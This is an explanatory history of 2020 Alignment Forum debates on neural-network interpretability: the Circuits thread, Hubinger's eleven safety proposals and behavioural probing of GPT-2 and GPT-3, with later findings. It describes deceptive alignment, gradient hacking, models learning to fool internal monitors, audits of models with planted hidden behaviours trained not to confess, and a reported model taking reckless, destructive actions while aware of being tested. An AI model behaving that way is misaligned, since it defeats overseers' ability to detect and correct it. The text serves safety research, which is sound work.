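# Interpretability on the Alignment Forum in 2020: circuits, transparency tools, GPT-3 and the logit lens

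## The background, and the response to the Circuits thread (March 2020)

Interpretability, which writers in 2020 also called transparency, is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Engineers choose a network's structure and feed it data, and a training procedure adjusts its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. The trained network works, but because nobody wrote its behaviour by hand, the people who built it mostly cannot explain how. During 2020, researchers on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, two discussion boards concerned with keeping advanced AI safe, debated whether anyone could find out how these networks work and how that knowledge would affect safety.

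A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and each is computed by a unit called a neuron. Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, so that each layer updates a running list of numbers instead of replacing it. A language model is a network that predicts text. It takes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process to generate longer text.

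The safety worry is that training rewards good outputs but leaves open how the network arrives at them. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained model pursues the objective that its training rewarded. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the training objective. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a model with a different goal behaves well during training so that training leaves it unchanged. Watching such a model's behaviour would not reveal its goal, because it behaves well for as long as anyone is checking. This is why safety researchers were interested in examining the inside of networks.

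### Olah's case for looking inside

Chris Olah led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. His views on safety had gone largely unrecorded until Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, wrote them up. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) listed four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth.) Olah commented that the description was pretty accurate.

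Auditing was at the top. Before releasing a system, its makers could examine it with interpretability tools, and if it had learned the wrong thing, they could discard it and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. Clarity measured its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher modifies a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to find the modification using only interpretability tools, without seeing the network's errors. Deliberate design came next. Engineers would improve models by understanding them rather than by trying things until a benchmark score rose. People could also give feedback on process, rewarding a model during training for how it reached an answer. The most speculative idea was "microscope AI", which means training a model only to predict, never letting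 it act, and studying its internals to learn what it has learned about the world. Olah himself thought microscopes unlikely to compete with systems that act.

Hubinger noted that the plan's audits help only while the system is not actively deceiving the tools, so they do not cover deceptive alignment. He also warned that rewarding a legible process may produce a model that only looks legible.

All of this depends on whether anyone can understand a powerful network, and Olah was unusually hopeful that they could. He expected interpretability to get worse as models grew past very simple ones, because a middling model lacks the capacity for clean concepts and relies on muddled ones. It would then improve up to about human level, and decline again as concepts became crisp but alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to read than the weaker AlexNet. He imagined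 the end product as something like decompiled software, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel, but faithful to the network. When the commenter Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of Clarity answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. Clarity did not want interpretable approximations. The best tools of 2025 fall well short of that standard.

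DanielFilan, reviewing the post about a year later, was less persuaded. He argued that even if a network uses human-like concepts, they may be hard to recover from its neurons, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from brain wiring. He also doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would scale.

### "Zoom In" and the dog-head circuit

On 10 March 2020 Distill, an online journal that Olah had founded, opened a series called the Circuits thread. In its first essay Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to treat single neurons, and even single weights, as objects worth thousands of hours of study, the way early microscopists treated cells. They put forward three claims and called them speculative:

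- **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is to say a weighted combination of neurons, and often just one neuron.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that carry out a recognisable computation. People can study and understand these too.
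- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

Most of the examples came from InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons and sorts photographs into categories, about a hundred of them kinds of dog. One circuit, spanning four layers, recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces:

1. The network builds two mirrored pathways over three layers. One contains detectors for left-facing parts and heads, the other the matching detectors for right-facing ones.
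2. At each step the pathways inhibit each other: negative weights run from the left-facing units to the right-facing ones and back, which sharpens the contrast between the two cases.
3. Position matters as well. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. In the units for "head with neck", those grids are positive for a head only on the correct side of the neck.
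4. In the last step, new neurons take positive input from both pathways and so respond to a dog's head in either orientation. Here the grids extend from the centre in opposite directions for the two cases, so that the snouts converge on the same point.

The team called this pattern "unioning over cases". What surprised them was that a cruder solution was available. The network could have responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout without caring where each part sat. (Some more direct routes to the later head detectors do exist alongside the two pathways.)

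Olah and colleagues proposed a test from natural science to tell whether such an account is true or just an appealing interpretation of images. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the account above is right, deleting the negative weights between the pathways should blur the distinction between left and right. The essay left that experiment on the dog circuit to a future article. For curve detectors, the team had gone further and set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the result substantially mimicked the original. They conceded that the trade-off for this rigour is that a statement about a circuit covers very little of what the whole model does.

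They also acknowledged that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. The essay attributed polysemantic neurons to what it called superposition. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to car windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and the network uses fewer neurons. A network can do this with many features because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are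 almost perpendicular.

The evidence for universality was thin, and "Zoom In" called it anecdotal. Curve detectors and detectors of the boundary between coarse and fine texture appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but these are low-level features. Showing that whole circuits recur would require finding the same weights between the same features in several models, which the team had not yet done systematically. However, Hubinger's 2019 post had already cited the left-and-right dog circuit as one that Clarity kept finding.

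### The argument under Hubinger's linkpost

Hubinger posted a link to the essay on the forum and praised it warmly. He thought its claims were specific and testable enough to build a field on, because once people accept that meaningful circuits exist, finding another one counts as a scientific result.

A commenter replied with the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. A cell's next step is easy to predict, but predicting whether it will be on after a million steps, from a random start, seems to require running the whole simulation. The commenter asked what an interpretability tool for that would look like. The answer was that many computations probably are unreadable, including SHA-256, a function that cryptographers designed to scramble its input. Trained networks differ because they learn from the physical world, which is full of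 large structures, such as trees and cars, that recur and behave predictably despite differences in small detail. The networks may well mirror that structure. Others added that even Life has many known stable patterns, and that an algorithm called Hashlife uses Life's redundancy to simulate it enormously faster, which SHA-256 is designed to prevent.

This reply gives a good reason to expect structure in a network, but it doesn't answer DanielFilan's objection that the structure may still be hard to extract from the weights.

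Another commenter, who had not yet read the essay, thought the power of residual networks counted against it. These networks can have a great many layers, each making a small adjustment to a running list of numbers. To the commenter, this suggested a continuous "massaging" of the data rather than a human-friendly decision tree. The essay partly answers this objection, since one of the networks in which the team found curve detectors was residual. But finding the same early features there does not settle how the later computation works.

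The exchange with the most bearing on safety began with a number. Suppose researchers become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights, a commenter wrote, and the remaining 5% hides something important, such as a mesa-optimizer or deception? The replies went in quite different directions:

- One commenter took "Zoom In" as basic science, with safety benefits to follow from understanding. They did suggest a check: rebuild the understood 95% as a separate, fully transparent program and measure how much performance it loses. A large loss would count against the circuits method even as science.
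- Another hoped that, once researchers knew what causes readable circuits to form, they could train networks to have more of them, push 95% to 99.9%, and prune the rest.
- Hubinger doubted that anything as big as an optimizer or deceptive reasoning would end up in the unexplained part by chance. Something would have to be hiding it, for instance a deceptive model manipulating its own training ("gradient hacking"). If so, 95% might be enough, provided that overseers used it during training to steer the model away from ever becoming deceptive. This is the idea behind relaxed adversarial training and myopia, which the next section takes up. He granted that a model might come to fool the tools simply through training against them, but expected that to be easier to handle than a deliberate adversary.
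- The objection to Hubinger was that important computation may be hard to read by default. The commenter cited research arguing that image classifiers rely on real but humanly invisible patterns, and imagined a recurrent network that implements a finite state machine, a simple step-by-step procedure, in a tangled way. Nobody hides anything in that case, and the computation still matters.

Hubinger said that he was hypothesising. The disagreement is about what ordinary training leaves in the unexplained part, which is an empirical question, and there is now some evidence on it.

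### The three claims since 2020

Researchers still use the concept of features, but mostly no longer equate them with single neurons. Superposition turned out to be much more extensive in language models than in InceptionV1, and in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) made resolving it the focus of his team's research. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions, each ideally standing for one concept. There is still disagreement about whether these directions are the right units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons describe its computation as sparsely as dictionary features do, which lends some support to the neuron-by-neuron approach of 2020.

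The best new evidence on universality is mixed. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It captured 96.6% as much of the variation in their activations as four dedicated dictionaries did. Descriptions of its entries also carried over between models, although the training did not directly optimise for this. But the training did reward the models' codes for reconstructing one another's activations, so the result shows that one set of features can fit all four models, and is weaker evidence that each model would learn the same set on its own. Separately trained dictionaries have mostly different entries, even when only the random starting point changes. The essay's middle case, in which some lessons transfer and others must be relearned, looks about right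 for features. A shared dictionary does not show whether the same circuits connect those features in each model.

Anthropic, the AI company where Olah now worked, ran the most ambitious test of the circuits claim in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Like nearly all language models, Haiku alternates attention layers, which move information between token positions, with MLP layers, which process it at each position. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million features that were easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they kept the original attention patterns fixed, added "error nodes" to correct the substitute's errors, and drew a graph of which features drove which others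 on the way to the output.

Given a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then tested the graph on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. The circuit therefore passed a new form of the 2020 test, one that edits activations instead of weights.

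The authors' own figures show how much of a model this covers:

| Measure | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts on which the graph gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |
| Substitute's top next token matches the original's (no error nodes) | 18-layer research model | 50% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of inputs to important nodes that comes from features and not errors | 10-million-feature substitute, sample prompt | 0.80 |
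| Share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features all the way | same | 0.61 |

The 50% comes from a hard set of prompts, because the team left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. The match can be much higher on narrow tasks, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Even so, a 50% match falls far short of Goh's drop-in replacement.

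Some of the gaps are systematic. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why a model attends where it does. When Haiku is asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, it picks the option with 1945, but the graph omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. The residual-network commenter was also partly right. When Ameisen and colleagues built the substitute layer by layer, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, each amplifying the last. They got a readable graph by letting a single feature write to all later layers at once, but this risks describing a causal structure that the original model lacks. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours of human effort even for short prompts.

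### The 5% worry since 2020

None of these figures is close to 95%, so Hubinger's inference from 95% transparency to safety remains untested. They do support the commenter who said that computation can be hard to read by default. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal began. The user's obfuscation made the computation hard to trace without the model having to hide anything.

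Small models have the same problem. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, about 331 million connections. Many are by-products of superposition. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only does harm. They could delete the least effective 70% of connections with almost no loss in performance, but nearly half of all connections help on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret. They estimate that 2.43% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore means interpreting about 45 million connections, more than five times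 as many.

Finding a small part of a network that reproduces a behaviour is easier than understanding that part. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits with 5% of a model's connections had a median score of 0.90 for recovering its behaviour on the task used to find them, where 1 is full recovery. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in a 2025 study reached only 0.21. The same paper reports that removing the unexplained error terms from the main stream of activations, which is close to the check proposed on the forum in 2020, severely disrupted the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, circuits that stay stable across examples of one task tend not to be distinct from the circuits for other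 tasks.

Researchers have also tested the suggestion to train for readability. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained language models with most weights fixed at zero and got small, readable circuits with some loss of capability. Drori repeated the setup and found that such circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to the case people feared by examining a model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of pleasing the flawed scoring models used in training. Features for those flaws were active in every dialogue with a user, and suppressing them cut the chance that the model would show one sign of the goal, adding an unrequested extra rhyme after a poem, from about 48% to 12%. A concealed goal can therefore leave detectable traces, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. They saw "a very significant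 likelihood" that the method would miss computation that matters for safety, and wrote that a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

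## What transparency tools were to do in Hubinger's eleven proposals (May 2020)

Hubinger's answer to the 5% worry depended on overseers using interpretability while a model was still in training. In May he went into what that would take. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which he posted on 29 May, compares eleven plans for building powerful AI safely with the machine learning methods of the day. Most earlier writing, he thought, had concentrated on choosing a good training objective and neglected whether the trained model would actually adopt it. He put every plan through the same four tests:

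- **Outer alignment.** If a model really did pursue the training objective, would people like the result?
- **Inner alignment.** How does the training make sure that the model pursues that objective?
- **Training competitiveness.** Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this training without throwing the lead away?
- **Performance competitiveness.** Would the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI for?

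The last two tests are there because a safe plan changes nothing if it is impractical to follow. Hubinger also warned that these were his own versions of the plans, which their inventors might not endorse.

"Transparency tools" was his general term for any method that lets an overseer inspect a model's internals. They come up in all eleven plans, mostly under inner alignment, but their job varies:

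| What the tools are for | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Checking the trained model, and starting again if it fails | 1. Reinforcement learning; 7. Narrow reward modeling |
| Inspecting the model at intervals during training | 2. Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight |
| Producing a signal that the model trains on | 3. Imitative amplification; 4. Approval-based amplification; 8. Recursive reward modeling; 10. Amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective; 11. Amplification alongside a reinforcement learning agent |
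| Letting two debating models inspect each other | 9. Debate |
| Confirming that the model does no optimization, or keeps to its subject | 5. Microscope AI; 6. STEM AI |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions. In reward modeling, a second model learns from human feedback what to reward. Proposal 7 also belongs partly in the third row, because the human overseer's findings about the internals also feed back into training.

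### Why a check at the end may come too late

In the first and simplest proposal, developers train agents in a simulated world that rewards cooperation, honesty and following human instructions. They then inspect the result before releasing it, as in Olah's mulligan. Hubinger found it quite plausible that this check would catch a model with a wrong proxy goal, such as collecting coins because they usually lay near the real target. As in 2019, he did not expect it to catch a deceptive model. To deal with deception, developers would probably have to build the checks into training, so that a deceptive model never formed.

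That requires an overseer who can keep up with the model. Amplification, an idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is meant to supply one:

1. A person answers questions with help from the current model, *M*. Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for the person and the model working together.
2. Training adjusts *M* to imitate the answers that Amp(*M*) gives.
3. The improved *M* goes back to helping the person, and the cycle repeats.

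With unlimited data and perfect imitation, the process would end in HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's name for an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another.

In proposal 2, Amp(*M*), the person working with the model, also acts as overseer. Every time the target of the imitation changes, it inspects *M*'s internals for signs of deception or other catastrophic behaviour. The overseer is always at least as strong as the target that *M* was imitating, but it may not be as strong as *M* itself, because *M* may outgrow its target, for example by finding a more compact way to do the same thing. Hubinger confirmed in reply to a commenter that one can't conclude that the overseer is stronger than the model.

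Another commenter described a way the scheme could fail. The newest model might realise that its goals differ from its overseers' and decide to hide this. The previous version, while helping a person inspect the newest one, might do the same. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. The inspection would have to catch a model that would later become deceptive, before it had any deceptive thoughts to find.

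With intermittent oversight, a model could also become deceptive between inspections and start hiding the evidence. Relaxed adversarial training, which five of the proposals use, is meant to prevent this. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model on them. In the relaxed version, the overseer examines the model's internals to estimate how likely the model is to behave catastrophically, and training reduces that estimate along with the usual error. In proposal 3, for example, *M* is trained both to imitate Amp(*M*) and to lower Amp(*M*)'s estimate of catastrophe. If this works, every training step puts some pressure on the model not to become deceptive.

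Hubinger repeated his earlier warning that a model trained against a check may learn to pass it without meeting the condition it is meant to test. Later experiments on training against internal monitors showed that this happens, and many safety researchers now prefer to use such monitors for audits rather than as part of the training signal.

### Myopia, and what would make it easier to check

Looking for deception directly is hard, so Hubinger suggested that overseers instead verify myopia, a simpler property that rules deception out. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it comes to what HCH would answer, rather than for the output's consequences. Deceiving an overseer means doing worse now to gain later, so a model that gives no weight to later consequences has no reason to do it. Myopia was also his answer to the commenter's cascade, because if the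 previous version is myopic, it should never conclude that deception is a good strategy.

Myopia suits some of the proposals better than others. Imitation and approval both score one answer at a time, which suits a myopic model. Recursive reward modeling can reward long-term strategies, so overseers might have to settle for a model that ignores everything beyond the current episode. Hubinger suspected that this kind of myopia would be less natural and harder to verify. Proposal 10 adds a reinforcement learning objective, which could push the model away from myopia.

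In the debate proposal, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and each can win by showing the judge evidence of bad intentions in the other's internals. But the second debater often has to defend a position it doesn't believe, so a ban on all deception would make the debate unworkable. The debaters also need practice at catching deception, and somebody would have to produce deceptive models to give them examples.

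When a commenter asked whether verifying myopia meant a mathematical test or a human's judgement of a tool's output, Hubinger replied that nobody really knew yet. He hoped, and guessed, that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception. The central argument required a property that is easy to check and excludes deception, but myopia, the candidate, had neither a settled definition nor a test.

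### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, the fifth proposal, takes up Olah's idea of training a model only to predict and then studying what it has learned. During training, developers would use transparency tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimization, meaning a search for ways to reach a goal. Afterwards they would use the tools to extract its knowledge of the data, and people would act on that knowledge. The evhub post of 2019 uses Google Translate to explain how this differs from a question-answering system. The ordinary product gives you translations, while a microscope would give you all the knowledge of languages that the product contains but doesn't output.

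This avoids the problem of giving a model the right goal, since the model is supposed to have none. But building such a model may not be possible. To answer a question like "What is the best action for this agent in this situation?", a model of the world seems to need some procedure for comparing actions and picking the best, which is optimization. Hubinger saw three possible solutions: build a model that cannot answer such questions, have it estimate the answers without optimizing, or find some way to make those queries safe. He left open whether there is any sensible line between modelling and optimizing. Even if there is, the tools must find optimization before the model becomes deceptive enough to conceal it.

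Christiano had raised a more theoretical doubt. He argued that an ideal predictor, one that weighs every program that could have produced its data, might end up relying on programs containing agents who want to manipulate its predictions. Hubinger pointed out that no real computer can run such a predictor, and that practical approximations might be fine.

On competitiveness, Hubinger took GPT-2's success as a sign that training strong predictors would be affordable, but the cost of extracting their knowledge was unknown. Microscope AI is no use for controlling a robot's hands, or for the many small decisions where hiring a person would cost too much. It might do well where a few high-quality decisions matter most, as in running a company or directing research.

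STEM AI, the sixth proposal, involves a similar tradeoff. Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to confirm that it reasons only about those subjects. A model that has no information about people should be poor at deceiving them. But it also couldn't help with alignment research, which involves reasoning about people, and it might build other models that reason about other subjects.

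### How the forum received the post

Readers were enthusiastic. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, was glad to see the plans collected, because no single article had previously laid out even one of them in full. In his summary, seven of the proposals combine a recursive method for outer alignment (amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling) with a technique for robustness, and two pair a non-recursive method with such a technique. Microscope AI and STEM AI fit neither group. Shah disagreed with Hubinger's approach of judging an objective by its theoretical optimum, since the optimal policy for almost any objective is arguably to hack the score.

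One commenter graded all eleven proposals on how powerful the resulting system would be and how much the commenter would trust it in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got the only "high" for trust and the only "very low" for power. Reinforcement learning with a check at the end got the lowest grade for trust.

When a commenter asked about open problems, Hubinger named better interpretability, since all the approaches need at least some of it for inner alignment to work. The commenter agreed but found the term "transparency tools" vague. They added that somebody has to specify what counts as success for such a tool, and can get that wrong just as they can with a training objective. The complaint is fair, because the tools in the post have to detect deception, verify myopia, distinguish prediction from optimization and extract knowledge, and no method in 2020 could do any of these reliably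 for a large model.

In 2022 the forum user peterbarnett argued in *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* that overseers would like to begin at the first step, before any deception can develop, but would have little to work with. A network that has barely started training is close to random, so it contains no features or algorithms to inspect and is far too weak to help a person inspect anything. Developers therefore have to train it on some text first, and they need a reason other than oversight to believe that this stage does not produce a capable, misaligned model.

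That post also describes all but two of the eleven proposals as an outer alignment plan with oversight attached, which seems to contradict Hubinger's claim that all eleven need interpretability. It defines oversight as something with access to a model's internals that checks for misalignment even when the model's behaviour looks fine. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Oversight* page repeats the figure. Neither source names the two exceptions, but they are presumably Microscope AI and STEM AI, which Shah had also set apart. In both, safety comes from restricting what kind of model it is, with no separate plan for giving it a good goal. Someone still has to inspect the model's internals to confirm that the restriction holds, which is why Hubinger could include these two.

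### The 2022 "tech tree"

Two years later, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) split the vague term into eight levels of ability. The first three concern individual pieces of a model. Researchers would understand the pieces in a finished model (level 1), understand why training produced them (level 2), and have tools that stay accurate even when a model is trained against their output (level 3). Levels 4 to 6 extend these abilities to the whole model, provided that it is not deceptive, so that a researcher could say, for example, whether it contains any optimization. Level 7 is detecting deception as it develops, and level 8 is training it away.

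On this scale the Circuits work was level 1. Relaxed adversarial training needs level 6, and Hubinger called progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent". The scale also weakens the case for the mulligan, because a developer with level 4 tools can audit any model that isn't deceptive but has no way to tell whether a given model is deceptive.

Hubinger still thought level 6 would bring solving alignment within reach. With it, developers could forbid some precondition of deception, such as planning far ahead, before deception appeared. This repeats the argument for myopia, with two warnings. The precondition has to be necessary for deception, or a model could become deceptive without it. A short planning horizon also may not be enough, since a short-sighted model might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

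### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The auditing game that Olah's team played in 2019 now has a large automated version. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and set an AI agent to find them. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team taught each behaviour to one model through example conversations and to another through 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. It then trained two versions of each model not to admit the behaviour, one by a weaker method and one by a stronger method, which produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models taught from documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this last stage and about 2% after the stronger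 method.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had at most one extra tool in each condition. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools didn't touch the internals at all. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and the best of them, which had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, reached 58.0%. The value of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the team had trained the target:

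| Behaviour taught from | Training not to confess | Average success with an internal tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34%, roughly the same as chat alone |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone |

In the hardest group, the last row, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

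The internal tools had some successes. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with either of two prompting tools. In other cases, the investigator missed evidence that was available. A model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results had active features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator went on to ask generic questions about puzzles.

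Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models to keep quiet when questioned, but a deceptive model that plans around its auditors might do much more. The results therefore bear on the easier case, where Hubinger expected a final check to have a decent chance, and even there the tools often failed. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools, but planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave a concentrated trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) supports that suspicion with a method that isolates planted behaviours by comparing a model's weights with those of a reference model and keeping only the strongest direction of change. A dangerous goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might not leave such a concentrated trace. Olah's team was working on model diffing in 2019,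 when Hubinger suggested it as a way for an overseer to follow a model through training.

### Internals in pre-release assessments

Developers now audit real models this way too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that used interpretability to guess that a test model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. Anthropic used such agents to help audit Claude 4. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog places audits at several points while developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. This is close to intermittent oversight, and it starts after pretraining, as peterbarnett had expected it would have to.

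Some of the findings would have been hard to get from behaviour alone. In its June 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that it was doing something it shouldn't.

The assessment of its successor, Mythos 5.2, examined whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, a problem central to deceptive alignment. An investigator with interpretability tools went through each transcript of the automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts tied the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,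 cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the inspection led the company to qualify its confidence in the model but not to start over. cheema criticises the system card for offering almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

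## Questioning GPT-2 and GPT-3 from outside (2020)

Hubinger's plans assumed overseers who could inspect a model's internals. In 2020 almost nobody on the forum could do that with GPT-3, the strongest language model of the day. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2, so anyone could run it and record what its layers computed, as the logit lens post did that August. But OpenAI kept GPT-3, which was 116 times larger, on its own servers. People could use it through an interface that OpenAI opened to a limited number of testers, or through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran a modified version. Either way, they typed a prompt and read what came back. Learning about a model from its answers to chosen prompts is called behavioural probing.

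People mostly studied GPT-2 this way too. In January 2020 a LessWrong post, *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, gave it the sentence "Indiana Jones ducked as he entered the cave to avoid being decapitated" and had it finish a definition of "decapitated". The completions included "to chop off" and "to be killed", but only one mentioned a head. The post concluded that GPT-2 had a roughly correct concept of decapitation, and that this was understanding for most practical purposes. A commenter objected that people who pass such tests can also reason, whereas GPT-2 wrote sentences that both supported and opposed recycling. The post's author didn't dispute the inconsistency. The author and another sceptic eventually agreed that they saw GPT-2 in much the same way but used the word "understand" differently.

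The July thread *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* (2020) examined the model's reasoning in more depth. Alex Turner interviewed GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, where it played the physicist Stephen Hawking. He asked where a bullet fired straight up would go if gravity stopped forever after three seconds. "It keeps going up, and never comes back", the model answered, because the bullet leaves the influence of gravity. It later estimated that gravity would need about two minutes to bring the bullet down, which Turner calculated was roughly right for a fast rifle. But when he asked what would happen with three minutes of gravity, it again answered that the bullet would never come back.

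Turner marked the places where he had discarded a reply and asked for another. On one question, about a man pretending to read a French book, only about 30% of the replies were decent. In August he added that the game had used GPT-2 to write the first reply in each session.

### What a sample can prove

Does a right answer on the third attempt count? Gwern, a writer who had been testing GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface since June, had a rule for this: sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. His comparison was with IQ tests, which are hard to ace by accident and easy to fail on purpose. A correct answer to a hard question is unlikely to come from nowhere, but a wrong one has many possible causes:

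- The prompt may suggest the wrong kind of text, or give too few examples of the right kind.
- The model reads tokens and not letters, so it may not have the spelling or sound of a word to work with.
- The text that matters may no longer fit in the stretch that the model can read at once.
- The software that picks each token may pick badly. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that if it always takes the likeliest token, it can return the same wrong answer every time, even where generating several answers and keeping the most probable would nearly always give the right one.

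*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* asked GPT-3 how many eyes a foot has. GPT-3 answered "two", and the post concluded that the model wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense. Nick Cammarata, one of the "Zoom In" team, then showed that it would do so if the prompt included examples of calling out nonsense questions.

The rule works less well when there are few possible answers. One forum user asked AI Dungeon about 20 times how many cookies are on four plates with two cookies each before it answered eight. Another commenter noted that small numbers come up by chance. A third asked how to describe a model that explains gravity correctly 10% of the time and produces a non sequitur 70% of the time, and nobody had a definition of knowledge that settled the question.

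Gwern's rule also makes it very hard to establish that GPT-3 cannot do something. OpenAI refused access to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two of the model's critics, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the 157 tests they published in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis had written about the failures, but by Gwern's rule the successes are more informative. Gwern did accept some negative results. OpenAI's interface showed the probability of each token, and when he tested whether GPT-3 could tell odd from even counts of ones, the two answers stayed at about 50% each however many examples he added. That is better evidence of inability than a run of wrong answers, because the probabilities did not move towards the right answer.

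### Demski's question about puns

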